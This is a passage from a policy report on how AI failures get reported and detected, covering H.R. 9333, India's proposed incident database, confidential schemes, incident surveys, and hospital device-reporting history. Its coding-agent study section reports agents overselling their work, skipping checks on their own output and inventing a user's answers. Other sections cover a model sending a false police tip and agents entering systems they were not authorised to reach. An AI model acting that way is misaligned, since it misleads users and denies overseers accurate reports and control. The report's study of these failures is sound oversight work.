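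Other efforts have followed. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026) reports that on 12 November a US AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. CISA, which knows many of these companies, was missing from the White House's AI task force. Experts said this could hamper the task force's work with the companies (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, 2026).

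Even companies that hackers have attacked want legal protection before they talk. The Department of Homeland Security has replaced a council in which companies and officials discussed threats, and the new council's founding document omits the old one's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* quotes Health-ISAC's security chief, Errol Weiss, who says industry leaders had counted on those protections to speak candidly. A hospital whose own AI system failed has more to fear, since it can't present itself as the victim of a crime.

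### H.R. 9333

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would cover more than attacks. Deborah Ross, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333) on 18 June 2026 with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

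The House Science Committee adopted the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which directs NIST to support voluntary reporting of AI "flaws". A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It doesn't have to involve malicious intent or cause harm, so the missing blood thinner and the false note would both count, even though the pharmacist caught them in time.

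NIST would have to create a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one, and reporting to it would be voluntary. NIST could let a university or research institution run the database. NIST would also bring together industry, academics, civil society and government agencies to define terms such as "hazard", "failure" and "incident".

The bill is more cautious about incidents than about flaws. NIST would only gather interested parties to consider a process for tracking incidents and to assess whether it would be useful and worth the cost. NIST would have three years to report to Congress.

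McGregor welcomes the bill's definitions and voluntary start, but expects a difficult political fight over terms and thresholds. The bill's greatest weakness is probably that it doesn't guarantee confidentiality or protect against lawsuits, so companies would still have much of their reason to fear reporting. NIST would have to consider rules for sharing and publishing reports, but the hospital's lawyer would want to see those rules before the hospital reported anything.

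A rival bill, Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would require AI companies to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS.

### India's proposed database

India's plan puts more emphasis on freedom from punishment. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which a committee drew up for the IT ministry, propose a national incident database that could query smaller ones run by sector regulators and other authorised bodies. Companies, public bodies and individuals could all report. The committee wants to protect confidentiality and encourage reporting "without the threat of penalties". It would keep the database separate from the channels through which people complain about harm, so a patient could complain without waiting for the hospital to volunteer a report.

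An earlier draft would have made reporting compulsory for public bodies but voluntary for private ones. According to *Government panel suggests AI incident* (2025), its purpose was to learn the "actual incidence of AI-related risks in India". Voluntary reports can't measure that, because nobody would know what share of companies had failures they didn't report.

The guidelines also cite the central bank committee's call for tolerance of "first time/one-off aberrations". Such tolerance makes sense for a clerk's mistake but is harder to apply to software. If the hospital's system left medicines out of 300 letters before anyone noticed, a regulator could count that as one error or 300.

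The database was still a plan in February 2026. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, lists the groundwork for it as a short-term task and its launch as a medium-term one.

### How a confidential scheme could work

The hospital would first ask who receives the report. A regulator that can fine the hospital is a poor choice, and so is the vendor, which might want to keep the fault quiet. A university, an ISAC or a government body without enforcement powers would be better. The recipient's staff would need to understand both AI systems and hospitals, or they would not know what to ask the pharmacist.

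The recipient could keep the pharmacist's contact details for a few weeks to ask questions and then destroy them. It would remove the names of the patient, the staff and the hospital. If only three hospitals in the region use the system, it might also have to leave out the date or hold the report until other reports arrive. It should keep the name and version of the AI system, even if the vendor asks it not to, because other hospitals need these to know whether the warning applies to them.

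In US health care, a 2005 law already offers legal protection that could cover such a report. Hospitals can voluntarily send accounts of errors to patient safety organisations, and lawyers generally cannot obtain those accounts for use in court. The medical record is still available, so a patient harmed by the missing blood thinner could use the letter and the record to sue, but not the pharmacist's explanation to the safety organisation. No comparable law covers AI failures at retailers and law firms.

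The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies in any industry that share information about cyber threats, but it was close to expiring in mid-November 2026. Lawmakers could copy its approach for AI failures, but they would have to define the protected information carefully. Otherwise, companies could send every embarrassing document to the scheme and then claim they were all confidential.

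Members also need something in return. If the hospital hears nothing after sending its report, it will probably not send another. The recipient could reply within days if it has seen the same fault elsewhere, and send all members a monthly summary of what went wrong and how others fixed it.

### Schemes that already operate

In October 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened a confidential channel for AI incidents. Contributors can receive anonymised data about each other's cases. MITRE had worked on AI security with JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the hospital company HCA Healthcare, among others, so at least some large companies that use AI were interested. The public gets less, because the case studies MITRE publishes mostly describe attacks and security researchers' experiments.

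ECRI, a non-profit that runs a patient safety organisation, put AI at the top of its lists of health technology hazards for 2025 and 2026. The lists draw partly on incident reports and give hospitals practical warnings. They only rank the hazards, so researchers can't use them to work out how often AI systems fail.

| Scheme | Would it take the pharmacist's report? | Protection for the hospital | Stage |
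|---|---|---|---|
| US database under H.R. 9333 | Yes, as a flaw | None in the bill | Approved in committee |
| US AI sharing centre | Probably not, because nobody attacked the system | Undecided | No timeline in early 2026 |
| India's national database | Perhaps not, because the definition it cites requires harm | Confidentiality and no penalties, in principle | Groundwork in February 2026 |
| MITRE's channel | Possibly, though it concentrates on security | Anonymised sharing | Open since 2024 |
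| US patient safety organisations | Yes | Strong protection against use in court | Operating under the 2005 law |

Insurers could become another source, because companies have a good reason to tell them about failures. If a patient sues, the hospital has to notify its liability insurer promptly or risk losing its cover. An insurer with hundreds of hospital clients might notice the same AI system in several claims. Some cyber insurers already publish yearly statistics on what causes their clients' losses, and liability insurers could do the same for AI without naming anyone.

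However, insurers hear mainly about failures that lead someone to demand money. They would not learn of the blood thinner mistake that the pharmacist caught, and clients with a deductible have less reason to report small losses. A claims file may also record a medication error but not the software that wrote the letter.

Insurers' attempts to avoid AI risks could make their data on AI failures less accurate. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A company whose policy contains such a clause has a reason to blame an AI error on an employee, because the insurer might otherwise refuse the claim.

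### Companies that stay out

The most obvious objection is that the companies with the most to hide will not join. In the hospital's calculation, confidentiality cut the expected cost of reporting to $2,000. If the failure could lead to a $200 million lawsuit, the same small risk would bring the expected cost to $200,000, far more than the $5,000 the warnings are worth. A hospital that never checks its letters would also have nothing to report. Careful hospitals would therefore send a disproportionate share of the reports, and a reader could wrongly conclude that they had the most failures.

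Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, draws a similar lesson from cybersecurity. He told Bloomberg Government that when companies hide a breach, only the attackers know about it. He thinks compulsory disclosure by companies that use AI would also push their suppliers to fix problems earlier.

Defenders can reply that a scheme doesn't need every company to join to find a shared fault. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same letter-writing system and only ten join. If each of the ten independently has a 30% chance of noticing and reporting the fault within a month, the chance that at least one does is about 97%. The vendor could then correct the fault for all 50. This is a good answer for faults in the model or the vendor's software, but it doesn't work if the danger comes from one hospital's decision to stop double-checking letters, because only that hospital could report it.

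### What secrecy costs victims and researchers

Suppose another patient goes home without the blood thinner and has a stroke. The hospital sends a frank report to the confidential scheme. The family has the letter and can obtain the medical record, but they may never learn that the system recorded a check that was never done, or that four other hospitals had reported the same fault.

Defenders argue that the family loses nothing through confidentiality, because without it the hospital would not report frankly. That is reasonable if the law protects only the report, but wrong if the hospital could also hide transcripts and emails that existed before it reported. Any protection should therefore exclude those records. The scheme could also publish each fault with the system's name and version, which would help the family's lawyer without identifying the hospitals that reported it.

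Researchers may need more detail than a summary gives. A summary of 40 reports might leave out the instructions that the hospitals gave the system, which could be the main cause of the failures. Vetted researchers could read the full reports under a confidentiality agreement, but companies might reasonably worry about leaks.

### Errors without an attacker

A security scheme would leave out most of the failures that matter here. The hospital's system omitted the medicine without anyone hacking or tricking it. Even if the government encourages hospitals to report AI-powered attacks confidentially, the pharmacist will still have nowhere to report the omission.

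McGregor accepts this limitation, which is why he wants governments to label such data clearly as AI security-incident data. He argues that a modest system that exists is better than a comprehensive one that never gets through the legislature, and that governments can expand it later. But he also describes an article for the OECD in which he and Kathrin Grosse warned that security methods fit other kinds of incident badly. If so, governments may have to build a second system for ordinary errors instead of expanding the first.

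H.R. 9333 suggests that they may not have to wait. Its definition of a flaw covers ordinary errors from the start, and the committee still approved the bill with no votes against. Legislators may be less afraid of collecting evidence about AI failures than McGregor expects, at least while reporting is voluntary.

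## How much goes unseen, and whether companies notice their own failures

Reporting duties, whistleblower protection and voluntary schemes can reveal only failures that somebody inside the company has noticed. These measures could reveal a lot if companies notice most of their AI failures and keep quiet about them, but if companies overlook most of them, outsiders will learn little until someone looks for the failures.

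In the home insurer example, nobody noticed 700 of the 1,000 wrong closures, but that number is hypothetical. There seems to be no measurement, for any industry, of the share of failures that go unnoticed. The available evidence comes from surveys of companies, samples of transcripts and a few failures that somebody discovered late.

### Why surveys give answers from 8% to 98%

The lowest figure comes from a survey that Stanford University's AI Index ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of organisations reporting AI incidents at 8% in both 2024 and 2025. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes the respondents to the later round. In a separate survey, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), 51% of respondents at organisations using AI said their organisation had experienced at least one negative consequence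 from it in the past year.

Companies that sell AI products and services get higher figures. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding from the AI software company Dataiku. Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* gives a figure of 95%. Economist Enterprise (2026) found 98% in a study that the data security company Rubrik supported.

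| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | About 500 organisations, through people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment | An AI incident | 8% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | 1,753 people at all levels of organisations that use AI | A negative consequence of AI in the past year | 51% |
| Dataiku, as reported by Cawley | UK firms | An agent that went "rogue" and affected the business or its customers | Over half |
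| Infosys | 1,500 AI leaders | An AI-related incident in the past two years | 95% |
| Economist Enterprise | More than 800 respondents | A "disruptive" incident involving an agent | 98% |

McKinsey carried out the first two surveys in the table only about six months apart, so the date probably explains little of the gap between 8% and 51%. The wording explains more, because the AI Index uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, while a "negative consequence" can be much milder. In the 2025 survey, 30% of respondents reported consequences of inaccuracy, which could include spending an afternoon correcting an AI-written summary.

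The two surveys also asked different people. One asked those in charge of AI governance or risk, who hear mainly about failures that colleagues pass on to them. The other asked people at all levels, including those who handle the bad output themselves. At the insurer, a claims handler might answer yes while the head of risk answers no. Part of the gap may therefore be failures that somebody noticed but never passed on, which whistleblower protection could help reveal. The surveys don't show how large that part is.

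In the 8% survey, 87% of respondents in 2025 said that their organisation had had no incident, and a surprisingly low 5% said they were unsure. A company can't know that it has had no incidents unless it has checked. The insurer's managers, for example, would have honestly answered no while the agent was closing valid claims. In McKinsey's broader survey, 29% reported no negative consequences, which leaves about a fifth who didn't know or thought the question didn't apply to them.

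Other answers in the 8% survey suggest that respondents used the word "incident" inconsistently. About a quarter said that their policies on responsible AI had reduced the number of incidents, three times the share that reported having any. Some may have had incidents in earlier years, or may have been crediting their policies with preventing incidents. But many respondents probably also had smaller failures in mind when they answered the question about policies.

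Of the organisations that reported incidents in 2025, 71% had at least three. If incidents were spread randomly across companies and 8% had at least one, only about one in a thousand of that 8% would have had three or more. The most natural explanation is that some companies use AI much more than others, or for riskier work. Another is that a company that investigates one failure properly tends to find others. This pattern is suggestive at best, because 8% of 500 organisations is only about 40.

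In McKinsey's 2025 survey, too, respondents who attributed the greatest financial benefits to AI were more likely than others to report negative consequences. Their organisations used AI for about twice as many purposes, which alone could explain the difference. But Alexander Sukharevsky, a senior partner at McKinsey, says these organisations probably also use AI for critical work that needs sensitive monitoring. So a company that reports no failures may be careful, may hardly use AI, or may not be looking for failures.

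The vendors' surveys mainly show how widely the answers can vary. Infosys counts a wide range of incidents over two years, including regulatory breaches, privacy violations and security breaches. It advises companies to build safeguards into their AI platforms, a service it sells. Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments* describes another Dataiku survey, in which 59% of data leaders said that AI errors had caused business problems in the past year. This is close to McKinsey's 51%, perhaps because both questions let respondents count ordinary mistakes.

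Some companies don't know which AI tools they have, and a company that doesn't know an AI agent exists has little chance of noticing its mistakes. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that 17.6% of organisations could not determine whether their employees used unapproved AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier. For AI agents the figure was 21.1%. *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control* (Milburn, 2026) reports that only 23% of chief information officers in the UK believed they could effectively manage all their organisation's agents in real time. That is about 17 people, as the survey's British sample was 75, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

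### What 8,600 coding sessions contained

Transcripts are better evidence than surveys because they don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. In August 2026, researchers published a study of 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the researchers' own work, and nobody had staged them to provoke misbehaviour.

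The researchers looked for two kinds of misbehaviour. In "overselling", the agent's account would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the transcript supports. The claims agent's note that it has checked all documents is an example. In "monitor evasion", the agent weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission.

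A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. It was flagrant if, for example, an agent reported success despite noting a failure in its written reasoning, or repeated a false claim after the user had demanded accuracy. Serious consequences included unreviewed code going into live use and changes that were hard to undo.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 graded every transcript against detailed written rules. Whenever it rated a case severe, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the strongest defense of the agent it could and then decided whether to overturn the rating. The researchers had refined the rules on 100 randomly chosen sessions, checking severe cases themselves and comparing the results with a small hand-labelled set. In the public dataset, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion.

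In one of the severe cases, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software project and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them as decisions and presented a summary. The user noticed only because they could not remember being asked anything.

An insurer's AI agent could just as easily record, falsely, that a customer had confirmed the details of a claim. The customer would know the note was wrong but would probably never see it, and the claims handler who read it would have no reason to doubt it. Programmers are unusually well placed to catch such errors because they often use the results of the tasks they give an agent.

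### What such rates would mean for one company

If a company ran 10,000 sessions a month and its agents misbehaved as often as those in the public dataset, about 180 sessions would contain severe overselling and about 190 would contain severe monitor evasion. Some sessions could contain both, so the total would be between 190 and 370 a month, or roughly 6 to 12 a day.

At much lower rates, failures would still happen every month but would be harder to find. The table shows what the company could expect to find by reading 200 randomly chosen sessions, assuming the reader recognises every failure.

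| Rate of severe overselling | Cases among 10,000 sessions | Chance that 200 random sessions include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8%, as in the public dataset | 180 | 97% |
| A tenth of that | 18 | 30% |
| A hundredth of that | About 2 | 4% |

Even at the lowest rate, the company would have about 22 cases a year. If it reported no AI incidents in a survey, the most likely explanations would be that it knew of no harm from those cases or that nobody had noticed them.

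The rates may well differ in a claims department. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in the study. Without that user, the rate would fall to about 1%, and the 190 sessions to about 100. The researchers suggest that this user's sessions produced so many cases because they contained explicit rules about reviewing code, which gave the agent more to break. Banks and hospitals also have many rules about who must check what, so this user may be a better guide to them than the typical user.

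Coding agents also have a lot of freedom. Some can deploy their own code, whereas a company might only let its claims agent recommend a decision. Coding is still far from the most common use of AI in business. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 47% of respondents' organisations were rolling out chatbots on a large scale, compared with about 20% for coding agents.

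Errors by the judging model also matter when the behaviour is rare. If that model wrongly classed one honest session in 200 as severe overselling, and the second model didn't correct this, those errors would account for more than a quarter of the 1.8%. The researchers also counted false claims that the agent corrected later in the session, so some of the cases may not have harmed users.

Other features of the study could make its rates too low for office work. The transcripts recorded the results of the tests a coding agent had run, so the judge could check the agent's statements against them. The transcript of an agent that handles insurance claims may contain much less to check against. The researchers also found it difficult to catch agents that misled users by leaving something out, and they chose not to measure laziness, though an insurer would care about both.

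The study shows fairly convincingly that severe false reports are common enough for a busy company to expect some, but 1.8% is not a reliable estimate for any particular insurer. The study also can't show how many cases users noticed, because a user who spots a false claim may fix the problem or close the session without comment.

### People notice what monitors miss

The best figures on who detects AI failures come from Microsoft's cloud business. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) compared incidents in the company's generative AI services with those in its other services. People, rather than automated monitors, detected 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

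Relying on people slowed the response. Staff often had to pass these incidents from one team to another, and the average incident took 1.12 units of time to bring under control, compared with 0.65 for other services. (The study doesn't convert the units into hours.)

Most of these incidents were service faults, not misbehaviour by a model. About half involved poor performance, 36% were failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output, the category closest to a false file note. Software can usually measure whether a service is slow or has stopped. If Microsoft's monitors missed more than a third of such incidents, an ordinary company's monitors would probably do worse with a plausible but false note.

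The 38.3% is a share of detected incidents, which excludes any that neither a person nor a monitor noticed, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all incidents come to light. It does show that complaints and staff reports are worth taking seriously, even at a company with excellent monitoring.

For some failures, complaints may be the only source. Sidhu and colleagues point out that neither the provider nor the deployer may be able to detect an incident whose effects are spread thinly, so discovery depends entirely on the people affected. Those people may not notice either. If the insurer's agent underpaid each of 8,000 claims by €10, customers would lose €80,000 in total, but few would check the sum closely enough to complain.

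### Failures discovered late or by somebody else

On 16 October 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a "critical" advisory warning that autonomous AI agents had accessed the live systems of Indian organisations. The agents reached confidential data, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). None of the affected organisations detected the access themselves, and all of them learned of it only after the AI model's provider disclosed the findings of an internal review, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026). *Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents* (Aryan, 2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that "most" of the companies had no idea.

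These organisations seem to have been targeted by other people's agents, not their own. That should have made the access easier to spot, because security software is built to detect outsiders who enter a system without permission. But the insurer's claims agent has permission to open every file it handles, so when it closes a valid claim, there is no intrusion to detect.

The Indian cases support the view that model providers should watch for failures, since a provider found what the victims had missed. But they can't show what share of such intrusions companies notice. If the agency learned of the cases from providers, its advisory would leave out any that the providers missed.

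AI providers can also be slow to notice and report failures. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

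The police had marked the tip as spam, so they completed the first step of the funnel by recognising that something was wrong with it. They failed at the second step because they had no way of knowing that an AI company's model had written the tip. Anthropic had the means to find out but did not look in the right place for two months, so it took that long to complete the first step.

Anthropic builds the model, employs specialists in its misbehaviour and had strong reason to watch its own tests closely. A regional insurer has none of these advantages. But an insurer's AI agent does the same few tasks thousands of times, so deciding what to check should be easier than for a model that can visit any website.

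A few late discoveries can't establish how often companies miss failures. People write about such cases because they are embarrassing, while failures caught within an hour rarely make the news. The cases do show that even harm to an outside organisation can go unnoticed for weeks by everyone involved.

### How researchers estimated undetected fraud

Researchers on corporate fraud face the same problem, because they can't count undiscovered frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales got around it in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron.

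When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to be suspicious of the old accounts, as did investors, journalists and regulators. Existing frauds at these companies were therefore much more likely to be exposed than similar frauds elsewhere. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud about as often as other companies, the difference in how much fraud was exposed must come from the extra scrutiny.

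The calculation is simple. Suppose that a share *f* of companies in both groups had committed fraud. Normal scrutiny exposes a fraction *d* of frauds, and the scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed a larger fraction *D*. Then:

exposed fraud at other companies ÷ exposed fraud at Andersen's clients = (*f* × *d*) ÷ (*f* × *D*) = *d* ÷ *D*

The unknown *f* cancels out. Since *D* can't be greater than 1, the ratio is the highest value *d* could have. For example, if fraud came to light at 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen's former clients, normal scrutiny would expose at most a third of frauds.

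Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, and that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a likely range of 7% to 14%. The hidden share could be larger, because the auditors who replaced Arthur Andersen presumably missed some frauds too. But if Andersen was an unusually lax auditor whose clients cheated more than others, the method would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden.

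This weakness would matter more for AI. Suppose a vendor of AI agents that handle insurance claims went bankrupt, and its customers hired a new vendor, which rechecked their old files and found many false notes. The bankrupt vendor's agent might have been worse than its rivals' agents, so comparing its customers with other insurers would be a poor way to learn what the others had missed.

A supervisor could avoid the problem by choosing at random which companies recheck their files. Suppose 100 insurers all use the same agent, and the supervisor has 50 of them thoroughly recheck their files from the past three months. Those 50 find 300 false notes per 10,000 claims, while the other 50, working as usual, record 60. Because the groups were chosen at random, their underlying rates should be about equal, so insurers normally notice at most a fifth of their false notes.

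### Double checks and planted errors

A single company can also estimate what it misses. One method, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, relies on two independent searches. Two of the insurer's employees each check the same 2,000 files without talking to each other. One finds 40 false notes and the other 30, and 20 of these appear on both lists. The second employee has found half of the first one's cases. If that employee finds half of all false notes, and has found 30, there must be about 60 altogether:

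estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together, the two employees have found 50 different false notes, so about ten remain. This estimate is too low if some notes are so convincing that both employees tend to miss them, which seems quite likely with text from a language model. Pairing customer complaints with one employee's checks would work better than pairing two employees, because complaints and checks depend on different evidence. However, customers complain only about closures that cost them money.

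Planting errors measures the staff's alertness more directly. The insurer could add false notes to copies of 50 old files, mix them into the handlers' normal work, and count how many the handlers question. If they question 15, they notice about 30% of such errors. The planted notes must resemble real ones, and the handlers must not know which files are copies. The insurer would also have to make sure no real customer's payment depended on the outcome.

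Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, so the idea wouldn't be new to them. A company could keep the results to itself and would still learn whether its lack of incidents meant that little was going wrong or that staff weren't noticing failures.

### The audits and transcripts that would settle the question

The most informative study would be a random audit that measured both how often AI systems fail and how often companies notice. A supervisor or research institute would randomly pick 50 companies in one industry, then 100 sessions from each, for a total of 5,000 sessions. Outside checkers would compare every transcript with the documents, and for some claims they would call the customer or the plumber.

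Before the checking began, each company would hand over its complaint records, bug lists and incident logs so that the checkers could look up every failure they found. If 1.8% of the sessions contained a failure, there would be about 90, and if 27 of those appeared in the records, the companies would have noticed and recorded about 30%. The margin of error would be at least ten percentage points either way, because failures probably cluster at certain companies. The estimate would still be precise enough to show whether the companies notice most of their failures or hardly any.

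The checkers should also talk to the employees who handled the files and promise not to pass on their names. An employee may have known that the agent's notes were unreliable but not written it down, and without these conversations the audit would count that failure as unnoticed.

At 15 minutes a session, the reading alone would take one person about eight months. Software could do the first pass, but people would have to read some of the sessions it did not flag, or the audit would miss every failure the software missed. If the software flagged 300 sessions and the checkers found two failures in a random 500 of the other 4,700, it probably missed about 19, though an estimate based on two cases is very rough.

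Financial supervisors could order such an audit. For retailers and marketing agencies, researchers would have to rely on volunteers, and careless companies would be less likely to volunteer. A provider could help by drawing a random sample of its business customers and inviting every company in it, so researchers would at least know how many refused.

Donated transcripts would be quicker and cheaper to collect. The coding study shows that software can assess thousands of them, and a similar collection from claims departments, hospitals and law firms would show whether its rates apply there. Companies would have to donate a random selection, or everything from a given month, because sessions they picked themselves would prove very little. A thousand sessions from one company would be enough to measure a rate of 1.8% to within about 0.8 percentage points. If the content was too sensitive to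 share, the researchers' software could run on the company's computers and return only the counts.

Transcripts alone would be enough to establish how often agents claim to have done work they haven't done. They would be less useful for establishing how often agents misread policies, and they can't show whether anybody noticed a failure unless the company also donates its incident records.

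## Whether compulsory reporting brings failures to light: the record of other industries

A company that notices a failure in its AI system can keep it quiet unless the law requires it to report the failure, and even then it may not comply. There are no results yet from a general reporting duty on companies that use AI, so the best available evidence is how such duties have worked in other industries, some of which have had them for decades.

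Compulsory reporting has a mixed record in other industries. Companies tend to report failures that an outsider could easily discover, such as car crashes, but far fewer of those that only their own staff could identify, even when a patient has died.

### Hospitals and faulty devices

A hospital that uses another company's infusion pump is in much the same position as an insurer that uses another company's AI agent. The manufacturer knows the product best, but only the hospital's staff see what happens to the patient.

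GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, surveyed a national sample of hospitals about problems with ten kinds of medical device during 1984, when reporting was still voluntary. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) found that 99% of the problems never reached the FDA. Hospitals told anyone outside the hospital about only half of them or so, usually by word of mouth. Manufacturers had to start reporting in December 1984, but GAO expected the requirement to help only slightly because manufacturers often didn't hear about the problems either.

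In 1990 Congress extended the duty to hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a hospital has ten working days to report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. Hospitals that fail to report can face warning letters or fines.

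The Congressional Budget Office expected the 1990 law to produce about 40,000 extra reports a year. From 1992 to 1995, hospitals and other facilities sent the FDA about 3,200 a year, according to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997). The law didn't require most of these reports. At least 57% concerned malfunctions, or injuries that the hospital only had to report to the manufacturer.

The duty may have worked better than these figures suggest. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about injuries that hospitals report to them, and manufacturers' reports rose from about 19,000 a year in 1987–90 to 70,600 in 1991–94. GAO could not tell how much of the increase came from hospitals, because manufacturers did not have to name their sources. Breast implants accounted for nearly a third of manufacturers' reports from 1992 to 1994.

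Death reports allow a better check, since hospitals had to send them directly to the FDA. Over four years, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths and hospitals and other facilities reported 978. Manufacturers had to pass on every death that a health professional reported to them, even if they knew their device wasn't to blame, while hospitals had to report only deaths that they believed a device had caused or contributed to. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but the FDA concluded in 1993 that there was "obviously gross underreporting or misunderstanding".

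Many hospitals didn't know the rules. In a 1993 survey in three states, only 46% of 468 facilities knew about their duty to report. The FDA didn't publish the final regulation until December 1995, four years late. Staff also worried about liability. The 1990 law generally kept hospitals' reports out of private lawsuits, but this could reassure only staff who knew about the protection and trusted it.

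For a long time, hospitals also had little reason to fear the FDA. In 2007, hospitals and nursing homes sent the FDA 39% of their death and injury reports late, HealthLeaders reports. The health department's inspector found that the FDA's device centre "rarely acts" on late reports, according to Becker's Spine Review's *HHS Report Criticizes Oversight of Device Safety by FDA Device Center*.

In late 2015 the FDA inspected 17 hospitals that it chose because it already knew of safety problems with devices there. Twelve had failed to report deaths or injuries promptly, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*, but that share is not an estimate for hospitals in general. One had not reported the death of a patient whose infection was probably linked to 14 others from contaminated scopes. The FDA published the violations but planned no further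 action. The head of its device centre acknowledged that the agency "has not enforced the reporting requirements" for hospitals, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

The FDA also struggled to keep up with the reports it received. In the mid-1990s it put off processing almost 50,000 malfunction reports from manufacturers, some for nearly two years, so that it could handle reports of deaths and injuries first. Malfunction reports can warn of a danger before anyone is hurt, so the delay defeated much of the purpose of collecting them.

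To overcome underreporting, the FDA later recruited more than 350 facilities, mostly hospitals, into a programme called MedSun. They send about 7.5 reports per hospital each year, compared with 0.045 before, according to GAO. The lower figure seems to come from dividing the 3,200 reports among all 70,000 regulated facilities, including nursing homes, so the comparison is unfair. But even if the roughly 6,000 US hospitals had sent all 3,200, they would have averaged only about half a report each. MedSun's hospitals are probably larger and more interested in safety than most, which may explain some of the difference.

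### Patient harm that hospitals never recorded

The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, checked hospitals' incident reports against an independent review of medical records. Doctors read the records of a national sample of patients and identified any harm from their care. The inspector general then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system contained each harmful event.

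HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 40 of 293 harmful events and missed an estimated 86%. They had captured only 2 of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. All 189 hospitals had an incident reporting system, so a lack of systems does not explain the missed events. Some hospitals may have failed to find or hand over records two years after the event, so the true share missed could be somewhat lower.

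In 62% of all cases, hospital administrators thought staff had not reported the event because they didn't see it as something to report. For example, nobody had made an obvious mistake, or the harm seemed minor or was a known side effect. In another 25%, staff normally reported that type of event but hadn't this time, perhaps because they were busy or assumed a colleague would. None of the 34 hospitals that HHS OIG interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report.

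Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of the 17 catheter-related events. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, while a catheter infection develops over days and looks like a normal complication. The imaginary insurer's wrong closures are much more like the infections, because each looks like a routine decision and nothing visibly breaks.

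Hospitals have since become better at recording harm. HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals had recorded 94 of 266 events, or 35%, compared with 14% ten years earlier. They had missed 49%, and the other 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Some of the improvement may come from counting more kinds of surveillance system. Hospitals were still no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm.

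The inspector also checked what hospitals did with the 94 events they had recorded. Federal or state rules required them to report 15, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. The reporting rate was higher for events they had to report, at 33% against 9%, but the numbers are small and the voluntary figure leaves out confidential reports to patient safety organisations.

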